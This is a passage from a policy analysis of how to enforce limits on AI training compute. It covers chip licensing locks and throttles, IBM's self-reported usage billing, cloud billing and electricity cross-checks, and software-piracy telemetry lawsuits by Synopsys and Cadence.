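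This is close to what a meter for accelerator-hours needs, and Intel built it into processors on general sale. A regulator could compare the two kinds of counter: if a chip had been on for 8,000 hours and its AI circuits had been active for 7,500, the owner could not plausibly claim it was a spare. But Intel's meter counted time for a handful of optional features, not operations across the whole chip. The customer's own computer also had to read the meter and send the result, so an owner could keep Intel from checking usage by not sending it.

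Intel On Demand seems to have ended for commercial reasons. Intel archived the project's public code repository on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* noted that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors don't include On Demand. Customers had complained about paying twice for circuits already in processors they owned, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* doubted that the program was ever widely adopted.

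None of these accounts mentions anyone breaking the lock. That is only weak evidence that the lock is strong, because few people had much reason to try. An attacker would have gained faster data compression, while someone who unlocked a shipment of AI chips could train a frontier model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cited Intel On Demand as a licensing system already in commercial use. Intel On Demand still shows that a chipmaker can build such a system, but it no longer shows that customers will accept one voluntarily.

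### Petrie's design for offline licensing

Under Petrie's proposal, an AI chip would stop computing unless it had an unused license from a regulator. Each license would be a small signed file containing mainly the chip's identity, a license number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 6.4 days at 1.8 billion cycles a second, so an operator with 10,000 chips would need around 1,560 new licenses a day. The licensing would work offline, since the operator can fetch the licenses separately and load them into chips that have no internet connection.

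When the chip starts, or uses up an allowance, its firmware would go through these steps:

1. Look for a license in the chip's memory.
2. Check that the license names this chip and has a higher number than any license the chip has already used.
3. Check the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware.
4. Record the license as used and add its cycles to the allowance.
5. Subtract cycles as the chip works, and halt when none remain.

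The regulator would keep the private key for signing licenses, and the chip would hold no secret that could be used to make them. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators in case one key leaks. The chipmaker would keep a different private key for signing firmware, and someone who stole it could sign firmware that omits the license check. Petrie would leave licensing decisions to the regulator because a chipmaker has a commercial interest in approving its own customers.

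An owner controls every signal that reaches the chip and can block a command to shut down. With an expiring allowance, blocking the renewal makes the chip stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building rules into AI hardware, concludes that requiring an unexpired license is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An owner could prepare for a refused renewal by stockpiling licenses. To limit stockpiling, Petrie would require proof that chips had used their old licenses before the regulator issued more.

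Recording used licenses is hard because an owner who can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state can make a used license look new again. Petrie prefers to record them with tiny fuses in the chip that can change only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse and lasts 6.4 days, 100 fuses would run out after 21 months. Frequent restarts would use them up sooner, because under this design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. For a five-year life without restarts, each license would have to last at least 18 days, which would give the regulator slower control.

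An owner could also try to reinstall genuine firmware from before the license check existed. Chips can prevent this with a counter that records the oldest version they will accept, but the counter has to move forward after every flawed release. Otherwise chips will accept the flawed version indefinitely, because its signature is still valid. NVIDIA made this sort of mistake in 2021, when it accidentally released a test driver that removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its graphics cards. Petrie cites the mining restrictions as evidence that the engineering is feasible, and thinks a license check would be simpler because it doesn't have to recognize what the chip is working on.

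Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for offline licensing of AI chips would take three months, a more robust version six, and deployment perhaps a year. More than two years later, it remains a proposal. NVIDIA's description of the H100 suggests that the chip has the required security features, although Petrie couldn't tell how much protected memory was free. Owners of chips already in data centers would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. An owner that planned to break the limit and expected no more shipments would have little reason to accept.

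### Building the check into the circuits

Firmware puts the check in one place, and physical attacks on that place are the main weakness that Petrie did not resolve. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that spreads the check across thousands of small "security blocks" within the chip. Each block would generate its own random number and wait for a license signed for that number. It would perform a small but necessary task, such as routing data, only while it had an allowance. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

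An attacker would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If the attacker had to edit every block, and each edit worked 999 times out of 1,000, the chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks would be 37 percent. With 10,000 blocks, it would be about 1 in 22,000.

The calculation assumes that the edits succeed or fail independently. But a flaw in the block's design would be present in all 10,000 blocks, and anyone who stole the signing key could issue valid licenses for all of them. Petrie therefore suggests including several kinds of block with different cryptography, and some with none. The regulator would also have to sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, under Petrie's own assumption of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day.

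The chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulates throttles built into the memory system of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent on the calculations used to run a language model. Performance settled at the lower level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. No software could reach the controls, so neither the operator nor an AI agent running on the machine could switch the throttles off.

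Reducing the capacity of the chip's shared cache, a small store of fast memory, greatly slowed the stage in which a model reads a prompt but hardly affected the stage in which it writes an answer. Slowing the cache's responses had the opposite effect. Training, like the reading stage, processes large batches of data at once, so reducing cache capacity might slow training more than customer service, though Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

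An 80 percent slowdown would stretch a 29-day training run to 145 days. This would give a regulator time to investigate, but it wouldn't enforce a ceiling on total operations. If a message from outside triggers the throttle, the owner can block the message, just as they could block a stop command. A safer arrangement would make slow operation the default and require a current license for full speed.

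### How much tampering a lock must withstand

Locks of this kind work well in phones and game consoles. But *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The owner of a locked AI chip could be such an attacker. If a chip costs $30,000, a physical attack at $3,000 per chip would add only 10 percent to the cost of the cluster.

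O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who would do little to defeat a lock, owners who would spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, and owners who don't care who finds out. A seal that shows tampering can deter the first two if inspectors visit, but the third would break it openly. Ansari thinks governments should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to build a chip that nobody can alter. This seems right for an agreement that its parties want to preserve. It isn't enough for smuggled chips, because no inspector will see the seal.

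*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing AI competition between states, sets a more modest goal for firmware locks, which is to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work and to supplement export controls, not replace them. But the same expected number can carry very different risks. Suppose smugglers obtain 10,000 H200s. If a physical attack works on one chip in ten, they get 1,000 working chips, and a run of 10^25 operations takes about 290 days. If instead there is a one-in-ten chance that someone finds a flaw in the firmware that unlocks every chip, the expected number is still 1,000, but the smugglers get either no working chips or all 10,000, enough to finish the run in 29 days.

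## Having the operator report its own use

IBM lets mainframe customers run as much as the machine can handle, instead of stopping them at a licensed level of use. Customers report their use each month and pay afterwards. A fault in this kind of meter never interrupts a job, and the customer has no lock to break. But IBM needs the customer's report to be complete and reasonably accurate, and it encourages reporting by charging more when no valid report arrives.

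### From system records to the bill

The Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool is a free IBM program that calculates the rolling four-hour averages behind the monthly charge. The customer runs it. IBM's manual sets out the process:

1. During the month, the operating systems record how busy the processors were and which products ran.
2. Early the next month, the customer collects the records from every partition and runs the tool, either on the mainframe or on an ordinary Windows or Linux computer.
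3. The tool produces a report for each machine, as a text file that opens in a spreadsheet.
4. The customer checks the report, explains any gaps and uploads it to IBM's website by the ninth.
5. IBM acknowledges the report and prepares the bill. Use in January affects the bill for March.

The customer has to keep the underlying records for at least six months in case IBM has questions. Some products don't record their own use, so the customer tells the tool which partitions they ran in, and IBM largely relies on what the customer reports.

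21st Century Software, which sells a successor to one of IBM's mainframe operating systems, tells its customers to send the underlying records as well as the report each month, which would let the company repeat the calculation (Hall, 2026, *VSEn SCRT*). The common problems Hall lists are mostly ordinary mistakes, such as reporting the wrong month, linking the wrong data files or forgetting to start the measuring program. A limit-setter should expect similar mistakes from honest AI operators, so one bad report would be weak evidence of cheating.

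### What the customer may change

IBM lets customers correct a report in some ways and not in others.

| Situation | What the customer may do | IBM's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster-recovery test | Exclude the hours | The test systems did no useful work, and the customer explains each exclusion |
| Unusual spike, such as a program stuck in a loop | Exclude the affected use | The customer explains each exclusion |
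| Wrong figure for a product that doesn't record its use | Enter another figure | The customer explains the change |
| Missing records | Explain the gap | IBM finds the reason acceptable |
| Any figure that the tool calculated | Leave it alone | Changing it invalidates the report |
| Records of exceptional use | Keep them in the data | Deleting them invalidates the report |

The report marks the places where the customer may type. IBM's *Getting Started with the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool* warns that even accidental changes elsewhere may lead IBM to reject the whole report. IBM adjusts the bill for an unusual month only if the customer explains it in the report itself, not in a separate letter.

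IBM accepts some reasons for missing records, such as that the partition ran only Linux. It doesn't accept the excuse that the partition was a "sandbox" for systems programmers or a place to test maintenance, because both count as billable work.

The rule for unusual spikes is much looser. IBM doesn't publish a list of qualifying situations, because it considers them unpredictable, and it normally trusts the customer's judgment. It contacts customers who keep overriding the tool's figures, for instance at the end of every quarter.

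AI operators would ask for exclusions too, probably for failed training runs and tests of new chips. An operator with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million accelerator-hours available in a 90-day quarter, so excluding 5 percent would exempt about 1.1 million of them from the limit. IBM's condition for recovery tests would be a sensible starting point. Under a similar rule, a test of new chips would count toward the limit if it also trained a model that the operator kept. A failed run should count in full, since its checkpoints may still be useful.

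### How missing data shows up

The tool's report lists gaps left by deleted records, both for each partition and for the whole machine. The partition lists are needed because an hour counts as covered for the whole machine even if only one partition supplied data. A compute report would likewise need to list gaps for each group of machines. Otherwise, an operator could leave out one group while the cluster as a whole appeared to have complete records.

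One system's records can also contain evidence about others on the same machine. When a partition supplies no records, IBM sometimes calculates its use from the processor activity that another partition recorded.

The rolling average partly protects against deleted records, because each hour's record also reflects use in the previous three hours. In the earlier example of a batch job that ran at 2 p.m., the averages for three successive hours were 95, 100 and 95 MSUs, so removing the middle record would lower the billed peak by only 5 percent. By contrast, deleting an hour from an accelerator-hour meter, which keeps a running total, would remove all of that hour's use.

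During audits, IBM also checks the customer's reports against weekly availability data that each mainframe has to send to IBM. The mainframe usually sends this data over a connection that an IBM technician sets up at installation. Customers without the connection can mail a disk or email the files, which makes the data much less independent.

### The charge for not reporting

If no report arrives for a machine, IBM charges that month's eligible products at the machine's full capacity. In IBM's pricing example, a machine rated at 110 MSUs has a billed peak of 73, so a missed report would raise the billed quantity by 51 percent. IBM needs only the machine's rated capacity to set this charge, and doesn't have to show what the customer ran or whether the customer meant to hide anything.

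The default has two weaknesses. A customer whose peak is 108 MSUs would pay less than 2 percent more by not reporting. A customer with a true peak of 73 could still save money by falsely reporting 60. The default gets customers to submit reports, but IBM needs records and audits to find the false ones.

### The License Metric Tool

IBM has a similar arrangement for its software on other servers. A customer that runs an IBM program in a small virtual machine on a large server can pay for the virtual machine alone, provided it uses the License Metric Tool or an approved alternative. IBM (2022) describes the tool as free but not "set and forget". The customer supplies the hardware, installs the tool, and puts a scanning program on every virtual machine that has IBM software. A central server combines the results.

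| | Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool | License Metric Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Mainframes | Other servers |
| What it measures | Highest four-hour average use | Highest processor capacity available to the program |
| How often the customer prepares a report | Monthly | At least quarterly |
| When IBM receives it | Every month | When it asks |
| How long the customer keeps the evidence | At least six months | At least two years |
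| If the customer doesn't comply | Full-capacity charge for the month | Full-capacity licensing |

The License Metric Tool has a second, milder default. IBM counts many of these licenses in processor value units, and most processor cores need 70 or 100 units each. If the tool can't identify the physical server, it counts 120 units per core. Suppose an IBM program runs in a virtual machine with eight cores, on a server with 64 cores rated at 70 units each.

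| Evidence | Cores counted | Units per core | Units required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 70 | 560 |
| Tool works but can't identify the server | 8 | 120 | 960 |
| No valid evidence | 64 | 70 | 4,480 |

Having two defaults makes sense because an honest customer with a configuration problem needs 71 percent more licenses until it fixes the problem, while a customer with no evidence needs eight times as many.

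The tool digitally signs each quarterly package so that IBM can detect later changes. But the package covers only machines whose scans reached the central server, so it can have a valid signature and still omit a machine where the customer never installed the scanner. Customers can also exclude programs that the scanner finds, with a comment to explain why.

IBM has become less willing to accept other evidence. It stopped allowing manual counts for licenses based on virtual processor cores in May 2022, according to its *Virtualization Capacity (Sub-capacity) Licensing*. New customers have 90 days from their first eligible installation to start using an approved tool, IBM says in its answers to customers' questions.

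### Contract audits

IBM sees these reports only when it asks for them, so it relies heavily on audits. Its standard contract for this software, Passport Advantage, gives it the right to audit customers, and IBM or an auditor it appoints may request the records.

According to IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Compliance*, a customer that adds a processor core without first buying licenses has to pay for the licenses and for support backdated to the day it added the core. IBM offers no grace period and no periodic settling of accounts.

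This is a weak deterrent by itself. Apart from any lost discount, the customer pays roughly what it would have paid on time, and it pays nothing if IBM never finds out. The threat of full-capacity licensing is a much stronger deterrent. Backdated payment would make even less sense for a compute limit, because paying for a training run doesn't undo it.

IBM tightened its Passport Advantage contract in 2023. Insight UK's *Major change to IBM Passport Advantage contract terms* (2023), a reseller's summary, says that customers must now keep an annual record of what they have installed and provide it within 30 days of a request. According to the consultancy Anglepoint, a customer that can't produce documentation at least 30 days before its support contract expires must renew support for everything.

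There are few independent figures on how often vendors audit their customers or how much they collect, and many of the figures in circulation come from firms that sell help with audits. One of them, Redress Compliance, handled 20 to 30 IBM reviews in 2024 and 2025. It reports that in a third of them, problems with the License Metric Tool exposed the customer to full-capacity charges, at 5 to 10 times the cost. These customers had sought help, so the share among all IBM customers is probably lower. Elsewhere Redress Compliance puts the multiple at 10 to 20. Both ranges are possible, because the multiple depends mainly on how much of the server the program could use. The multiple is eight in the example above and would be 16 if the virtual machine had four cores.

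Customers object to the work this requires. NPI, a firm that advises software buyers, argues that few large companies can assemble the required data in a month. The terms can also be unclear. IBM wants existing customers to upgrade the tool "promptly" but deliberately sets no deadline. The tool also makes what IBM calls a "best guess" when it matches installed components to licensed products, and a customer may not learn that a guess was wrong until an audit.

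Customers also suspect vendors of using audits to pressure them into buying more. IBM has a conflict of interest because it both determines how many licenses a customer lacks and sells the missing ones. A regulator wouldn't have that conflict, but operators would worry that their job records could reveal who their customers are and when a new model is in training. Inspectors would need strict confidentiality rules.

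### Cloud billing records as a compute meter

Heim and colleagues have proposed monitoring AI computing with cloud providers' billing data, which Ansari rates as usable today. Providers already record chip-hours and accelerator types, as well as the network connections between chips, power draw and network traffic.

Billing records have an advantage over IBM's reports, in which mainframe customers count their own use and benefit when the count is too low. A cloud provider loses money when it undercounts, and its customer complains when it overcounts, so the invoice stays fairly accurate. The provider could still give the regulator a lower number than it gave the customer, but then the two documents would contradict each other.

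In a related proposal, which Ansari also describes, Egan and Heim suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. Providers wouldn't need to see customers' data or code. If the threshold were 7 million accelerator-hours, enough for a run of 10^25 operations on H200s, the first warning might come at half of that. But a customer that bought 1.75 million hours from each of four providers would reach the threshold without triggering a warning. To catch this, someone would have to combine the providers' records, and the providers would have to identify the real owners behind each account.

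Counting hours also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. At that accuracy, a provider with 10,000 jobs a quarter would mislabel about 500. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, so for now the classifiers are better suited to choosing which jobs to inspect than to proving a violation.

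### Testing a report against other records

AI developers that run their own chips have no cloud bills, so whoever sets the limit would have to compare their usage reports with other evidence.

Suppose an operator with 10,000 H200s uses 20 million accelerator-hours in a quarter but reports 13 million, leaving out a run of 10^25 operations. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle, the site would use about 26.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but the reported hours would account for only 20.3. The operator would find it hard to explain why its electricity bill was 31 percent higher than those hours would produce.

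The same run would be much harder to find at a company with 200,000 chips, because it would add just over 1 percent to the electricity bill, and a hot summer could add as much. Monitoring power use also does little to catch an operator who reports the hours but lies about their purpose, since other heavy computing uses similar amounts of electricity. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

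| Record | Who else has it | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | The utility | A large run reported as idle time | Mislabeled work; a small run at a very large site |
| Chip deliveries | The chipmaker | Chips missing from the report | What the declared chips were doing |
| Customers' invoices | The customers | Rented hours missing from the report | The operator's own use; customers who help hide the work |

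Electricity bills and invoices complement each other. If the operator had rented out the missing 7 million hours at $3 each, its customers would have paid $21 million, which should appear in their accounts as well as the operator's. If it had used the hours itself, there would be no invoices, but its electricity bills would still include the power. An operator that generates its own power has no utility bill for it, but its fuel supplier should have a record of the sales.

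The limit-setter should also require the detailed job records behind each report, as 21st Century Software does of its mainframe customers. The operator should keep them for more than six months, because an investigation might begin after a model's release. The operator could send the limit-setter a digital fingerprint of each day's log, so that later edits could be detected, and keep the log on site until an inspector asked for it. The operator could still falsify a log before sending its fingerprint, but it would have to decide what to hide without knowing which records the inspector would compare.

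### What silence should cost an AI operator

IBM's default wouldn't work well for AI if a limit-setter copied it unchanged. Counting every chip as busy for the whole quarter would put the operator in the example at 21.6 million accelerator-hours. That is only 8 percent more than it used, and an operator with something to hide would gladly accept the increase. It is this small because AI companies try to keep their chips busy, while many mainframes have spare capacity.

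The default therefore has to exceed full use. If the limit is in operations, the limit-setter could assume that every chip ran at its peak speed, much as the License Metric Tool assumes the highest rating for an unidentified processor. The 10,000 chips would then count for 7.7 × 10^25 operations in the quarter, about 2.7 times what they would have performed at 40 percent utilization. If the limit is in accelerator-hours, the limit-setter could count twice the maximum, or 43.2 million hours. With an allowance of 20 million per quarter, one quarter without a report would use up that quarter's allowance and all of the next.

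That would be harsh on an operator that lost its records in a fire or a software failure. The limit-setter could reduce the charge if the operator let inspectors reconstruct its use from electricity bills, invoices and surviving logs. The operator should have to do most of the reconstruction, since it would otherwise have little reason to protect its records.

A large default for silence would also make lying more attractive. The operator in the example would be counted as using 43.2 million hours if it said nothing, but only 13 million if it filed a false report that was accepted. The default should therefore also apply when other records show that a report is unreliable. IBM similarly threatens to require full-capacity licensing when evidence from its License Metric Tool is incomplete or compromised. The limit-setter would then need to prove only that the report was wrong, which an electricity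 bill might do, without having to prove what the operator had trained.

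## Detecting and penalizing hidden use

An inspector can compare an operator's report with its electricity bill only after deciding which operator to inspect. Software vendors have to search more widely, because an unlicensed copy of a program could be on any computer in the world. Some vendors therefore build in a detector that alerts them over the internet if it finds a counterfeit key or signs of tampering. The chip-design software companies Synopsys and Cadence have based a series of lawsuits on this phone-home telemetry.

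### What phone-home telemetry records

Synopsys's software reports the network card address, IP address and name of any machine that uses a counterfeit key, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2018). Telemetry can also include user names, email addresses and the time of each use.

| Item | What it helps to establish | Its weakness |
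|---|---|---|
| Network card address | Which machine ran the program | An administrator can change it, as InnoGrit allegedly did |
| IP address | The company's network and the country | It is the server's address, even if the user logged in from elsewhere |
| User name | Who ran the program | It may be an account on a shared server |
| Email address | The user's employer | Not every user has a company address |
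| Date and time | How often use occurred | A script can start a program thousands of times |

A count of uses is only a rough measure of how much work people did. In a complaint against the University of Rhode Island, Synopsys (2021) alleged more than 135,000 uses of counterfeit keys on at least two workstations in under three months. If there were only two workstations, each started a program about every two minutes, day and night, which suggests a script. Cadence alleges more than 200,000 uses by at least 80 user names at a Chinese robot maker over three and a half years. That is about two a day for each name, a plausible rate for individual engineers.

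Telemetry fails on a machine with no outside connection. A firewall can also block its messages, and a cracker who removes the license check can remove the telemetry too. Vendors still catch people because many users of pirated software don't know about the telemetry or don't bother to disconnect. A company hiding a month-long training run would probably be more careful, and its chips don't need the internet to train a model.

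A limit-setter with a register of AI chips could notice when one stopped sending telemetry, which a software vendor can't do with pirated copies because nobody has a list of them all. If 2,000 of an operator's 10,000 registered chips stopped reporting, the limit-setter would know which site to visit, though unregistered chips would still go undetected.

### Synopsys v. Ubiquiti

*Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc., et al*, an August 2017 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Synopsys's allegations against Ubiquiti, a networking equipment maker based in San Jose. In the fall of 2013, a Ubiquiti project lead named Ching-Han Tsai told Synopsys that the company was interested in 21 licenses. Synopsys gave Ubiquiti a 90-day license to evaluate one program on two computers in San Jose. It later gave temporary keys to a Ubiquiti subsidiary with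 an office in Taipei.

Synopsys alleged that both companies had been using counterfeit keys since early 2014, under at least 15 user names. It said it discovered this in March 2016 and told Ubiquiti in May to stop, but that the use continued. It sued in February 2017, claiming about 39,000 unauthorized uses.

Only 626 of those uses, or 1.6 percent, came from an IP address in the United States. Almost all the rest came from Taiwan. This mattered because US copyright law doesn't cover infringement that happens entirely abroad. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a court award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. At the maximum, 39,000 acts would cost Ubiquiti $97.5 million, but 626 would cost less than $1.6 million.

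However, the addresses didn't show where the users were, because Ubiquiti had installed the software on storage in Taiwan and employees reached it by logging in to servers there. The telemetry recorded the server's address and the user's account on it, not the employee's own computer. Tsai had at least sometimes used the software by logging in from the United States.

In January 2018, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Ubiquiti could not keep its Taiwanese computers out of the evidence just because they were abroad. She cited an earlier case about a cable company that let viewers record programs on its central equipment. The appeals court had held that the viewer who pressed the button made the recording, not the company. Someone in California who uses a counterfeit key on a server in Taiwan might likewise be circumventing the license check in California.

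Ubiquiti offered a different hypothetical, in which someone abroad removed the license check once and Americans then ran the altered program. It argued that those later uses would not be circumvention. Beeler left the question open. If Ubiquiti was right, one act of cracking could lead to any number of uses without increasing the damages.

Telemetry from chips would create the same uncertainty about cloud customers. If a company in Shanghai rented chips in Malaysia, the telemetry would show a Malaysian address. That would help enforce a limit on the data center, but the American rule on remote access depends on where the customer is based. To enforce that rule, the limit-setter would also need the operator's login and payment records, and a customer could disguise its location by connecting through a server in a third country.

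### The claim that telemetry is spyware

Ubiquiti and its subsidiary sued Synopsys in return. A second order, *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2018), issued that March, describes their allegations. They said Synopsys had hidden "spyware" supplied by a company called SmartFlow in its programs, collected confidential information and shared it with outsiders. A related organization then allegedly used the data to press companies for "exorbitant" license fees. Ubiquiti also accused Synopsys of waiting two and a half years to complain so that its damages claim would grow.

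Judge William Orrick dismissed the subsidiary's claims under computer-abuse law, which requires a loss of at least $5,000 in cases like this one. The subsidiary hadn't described such a loss or any harm to its computers. It had spent money investigating, but would have had to do so anyway to answer the piracy accusation. Orrick also found the fraud theory implausible, because it depended on Synopsys having planned for Ubiquiti to keep using the software after its license expired.

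But Orrick rejected Synopsys's argument that a customer who installs a program voluntarily can't complain about hidden code inside it, and he let the subsidiary try again with more facts, so his ruling doesn't mean vendors may collect whatever they like. Synopsys had evidence that anyone downloading its software had to click through a notice about piracy detection, but Orrick couldn't consider that evidence when deciding whether to dismiss these claims.

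A compute limit should therefore not rely on secret telemetry. The operator's permit could list everything the chips report and who may see it. An operator that knew about the telemetry could try to block it, but if the chips were registered, the limit-setter would notice that they had stopped reporting. Disclosure would also make it harder for the operator to claim that the limit-setter had spied on it.

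### How the Ubiquiti case ended

In June 2018 Orrick allowed new racketeering allegations after finding enough evidence that Ubiquiti may have willfully ignored its employees' misconduct (Law360, *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*). That October, Synopsys asked for sanctions, accusing Ubiquiti of destroying tens of thousands of relevant files (Atkins, 2018, *Synopsys Claims Ubiquiti Destroyed Evidence in RICO, IP Row*). Ubiquiti replied that the destruction was unintentional (Hu, 2018, *Ubiquiti Says Files In IP Row Weren't Intentionally Destroyed*).

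The parties then settled. A January 2019 order in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* permanently dismissed all claims on both sides and left each side to pay its own costs. Ubiquiti and its subsidiary agreed to a judgment and a permanent injunction. No payment appears in the order, and no court decided whether the 39,000 uses had occurred. The order came almost three years after Synopsys, by its own account, discovered them.

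### Synopsys v. Sunlune

Sunlune, a chip-design company in Santa Clara, California, signed a general agreement with Synopsys in February 2023 and licensed three programs that August. According to *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Sunlune used counterfeit keys to run more copies than it had paid for and a fourth program it hadn't licensed. Most of the unauthorized use also took place in August, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman inferred that Sunlune had apparently intended to exceed the license from the start.

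Synopsys sued Sunlune in January 2024, when its telemetry showed more than 11,000 unauthorized uses under seven user names. Sunlune agreed to a preliminary injunction. A forensic expert who examined copies of Sunlune's disks found more than 15,000 uses, continuing through April 2024. The expert also concluded that Sunlune had destroyed evidence after the lawsuit began.

Telemetry accounted for about 73 percent of the known uses, but that may not be its detection rate, because some of the additional 4,000 uses probably occurred after Synopsys filed its complaint. More importantly, the expert examined Sunlune's computers only because Synopsys had already detected the company through telemetry, so the comparison doesn't show how many other companies Synopsys never noticed.

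Sunlune tried to defend itself without a lawyer, which US federal courts don't allow a corporation to do. Freeman struck its filings, and in November 2024 she entered a default judgment, meaning that Synopsys won because Sunlune had not properly defended the case. In a default judgment, the court accepts the plaintiff's factual claims except those about the amount of damages. Freeman awarded the maximum for each use:

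11,000 uses × $2,500 = $27.5 million

Freeman could not award the $37.5 million that counting all 15,000 uses would have produced, because a default judgment can't exceed what the complaint demanded. She wrote that she could not conceive of a more egregious violation. But nobody argued the other side, so the case is weak evidence of what a court would award against a company with good lawyers. The defendant was also a small company, so the $27.5 million judgment may be hard to collect.

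Sunlune's license gave it genuine software, a working license server and a reason to be running Synopsys's programs. Under a compute limit, an operator entitled to 10,000 chips would have similar cover for running 12,000, so a limit-setter should inspect operators that have entitlements as well as those that don't.

### Cadence v. Yunjing

Cadence alleges that Yunjing and its subsidiaries, which make Narwal robot vacuum cleaners in China, used cracked copies of Cadence's chip-design software more than 200,000 times between January 2022 and July 2025. Cadence says it has written to them since at least 2024 to request an audit, and that they neither allowed one nor stopped using the software. The companies say their policies prohibit unlicensed software, but they identified a third-party website as the source of the Cadence software on their computers.

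The defendants in *Cadence v. Yunjing* asked the court to dismiss the case because they had no employees, equipment or operations in the United States. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on March 17, 2026, and her reasons depended heavily on how Cadence's license system works.

A Cadence customer runs the license manager on its own server, but Cadence creates and keeps the license files in San Jose. The Chinese companies argued that only the license manager controlled access to the software, and that they had acted only in China. Cadence had never even made a license file for them. Judge Martínez-Olguín treated the license manager and the license file as one protective system, located partly in California. On that view, using a counterfeit file to avoid the system was circumvention within the United States. The companies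 also knew Cadence was American, so they could expect the harm to occur in the United States.

Cadence's license agreement, which sends disputes to California courts, gave her a second basis for hearing the case. The companies said they had never accepted the agreement, because the pirated installer clicked "I agree" automatically. Martínez-Olguín held that choosing such an installer was enough to show acceptance. The companies also argued that ordinary employees had no authority to sign contracts. But Narwal had advertised for engineers skilled in Cadence's software, which suggested that the company knew its staff were using it.

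These rulings allow the case to continue. The court has not decided whether the companies broke the law, how many uses count, or what they would owe. It also has not decided whether the agreement is too one-sided to enforce or whether a court could work out the missing price. No later ruling on these questions appears to have been published.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* called the result right but its implications "sweeping". If part of a program's access control runs through a server in the United States, the program's owner could sue a foreign company there even if the company has no other US connection. Other courts may not go as far. A limit-setter could still issue every entitlement from a server in its own country, which would give that country's courts a stronger basis for hearing disputes over forged entitlements.

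### Evidence and money in another country

Permission to sue a foreign company doesn't guarantee access to its computers. Cadence also sued the engineering company Syntronic in May 2021, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to approve a special method for delivering the legal papers (*Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Syntronic AB et al*, 2021). That August, Cadence asked to inspect the computers its telemetry had identified. Syntronic first swore that it no longer had them (*Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Syntronic AB et al*, 2022). In March 2022 it admitted that it still had 24 and had reformatted them all.

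A judge ordered Syntronic's Beijing subsidiary to ship the 24 computers to the United States by the end of April. The subsidiary argued that China's privacy law prohibited this without its employees' consent, and that they had refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) rejected the argument in June and set a new deadline, which the subsidiary also missed. In September, 13 months after Cadence's request, a second judge ordered it to ship the computers within a week.

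The telemetry survived the reformatting because Cadence had its own copy. A limit-setter dealing with a foreign operator should likewise collect its own copy of usage data while the chips are running, instead of expecting to recover it afterwards. It would also want the original permit to allow site inspections, since an operator has more reason to agree before it gets its chips than after someone accuses it.

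Collecting money abroad is harder still. Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. Cadence's chances against Narwal may be better than average, because Narwal has paid to advertise its products in the United States, and a court could try to seize money Narwal earns there. A data center that serves only customers in its own country would have no American earnings to seize. A foreign defendant can also sue in its own country, as one of the Yunjing companies has done by filing two antitrust suits against Cadence's subsidiaries in Chinese courts.

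### What counts as one act

The range of $200 to $2,500 per act becomes much wider when multiplied by thousands of uses. A vendor can instead claim its actual losses and the violator's profits, but the sum per act is attractive because it doesn't require proof of either. The table applies the range to the number of uses in each claim.

| Case | Uses claimed | At $200 each | At $2,500 each | Result |
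|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti | 39,000 | $7.8 million | $97.5 million | Settled; no sum in the court's order |
| University of Rhode Island | 135,000 | $27 million | $337.5 million | Allegation only |
| Sunlune | 11,000 | $2.2 million | $27.5 million | $27.5 million by default |
| Yunjing | 200,000 | $40 million | $500 million | No decision on liability |

The amounts claimed bear little relation to the size of the organization or the value of the work. For example, the claim for two workstations in Rhode Island is larger than the claim for all of Ubiquiti.

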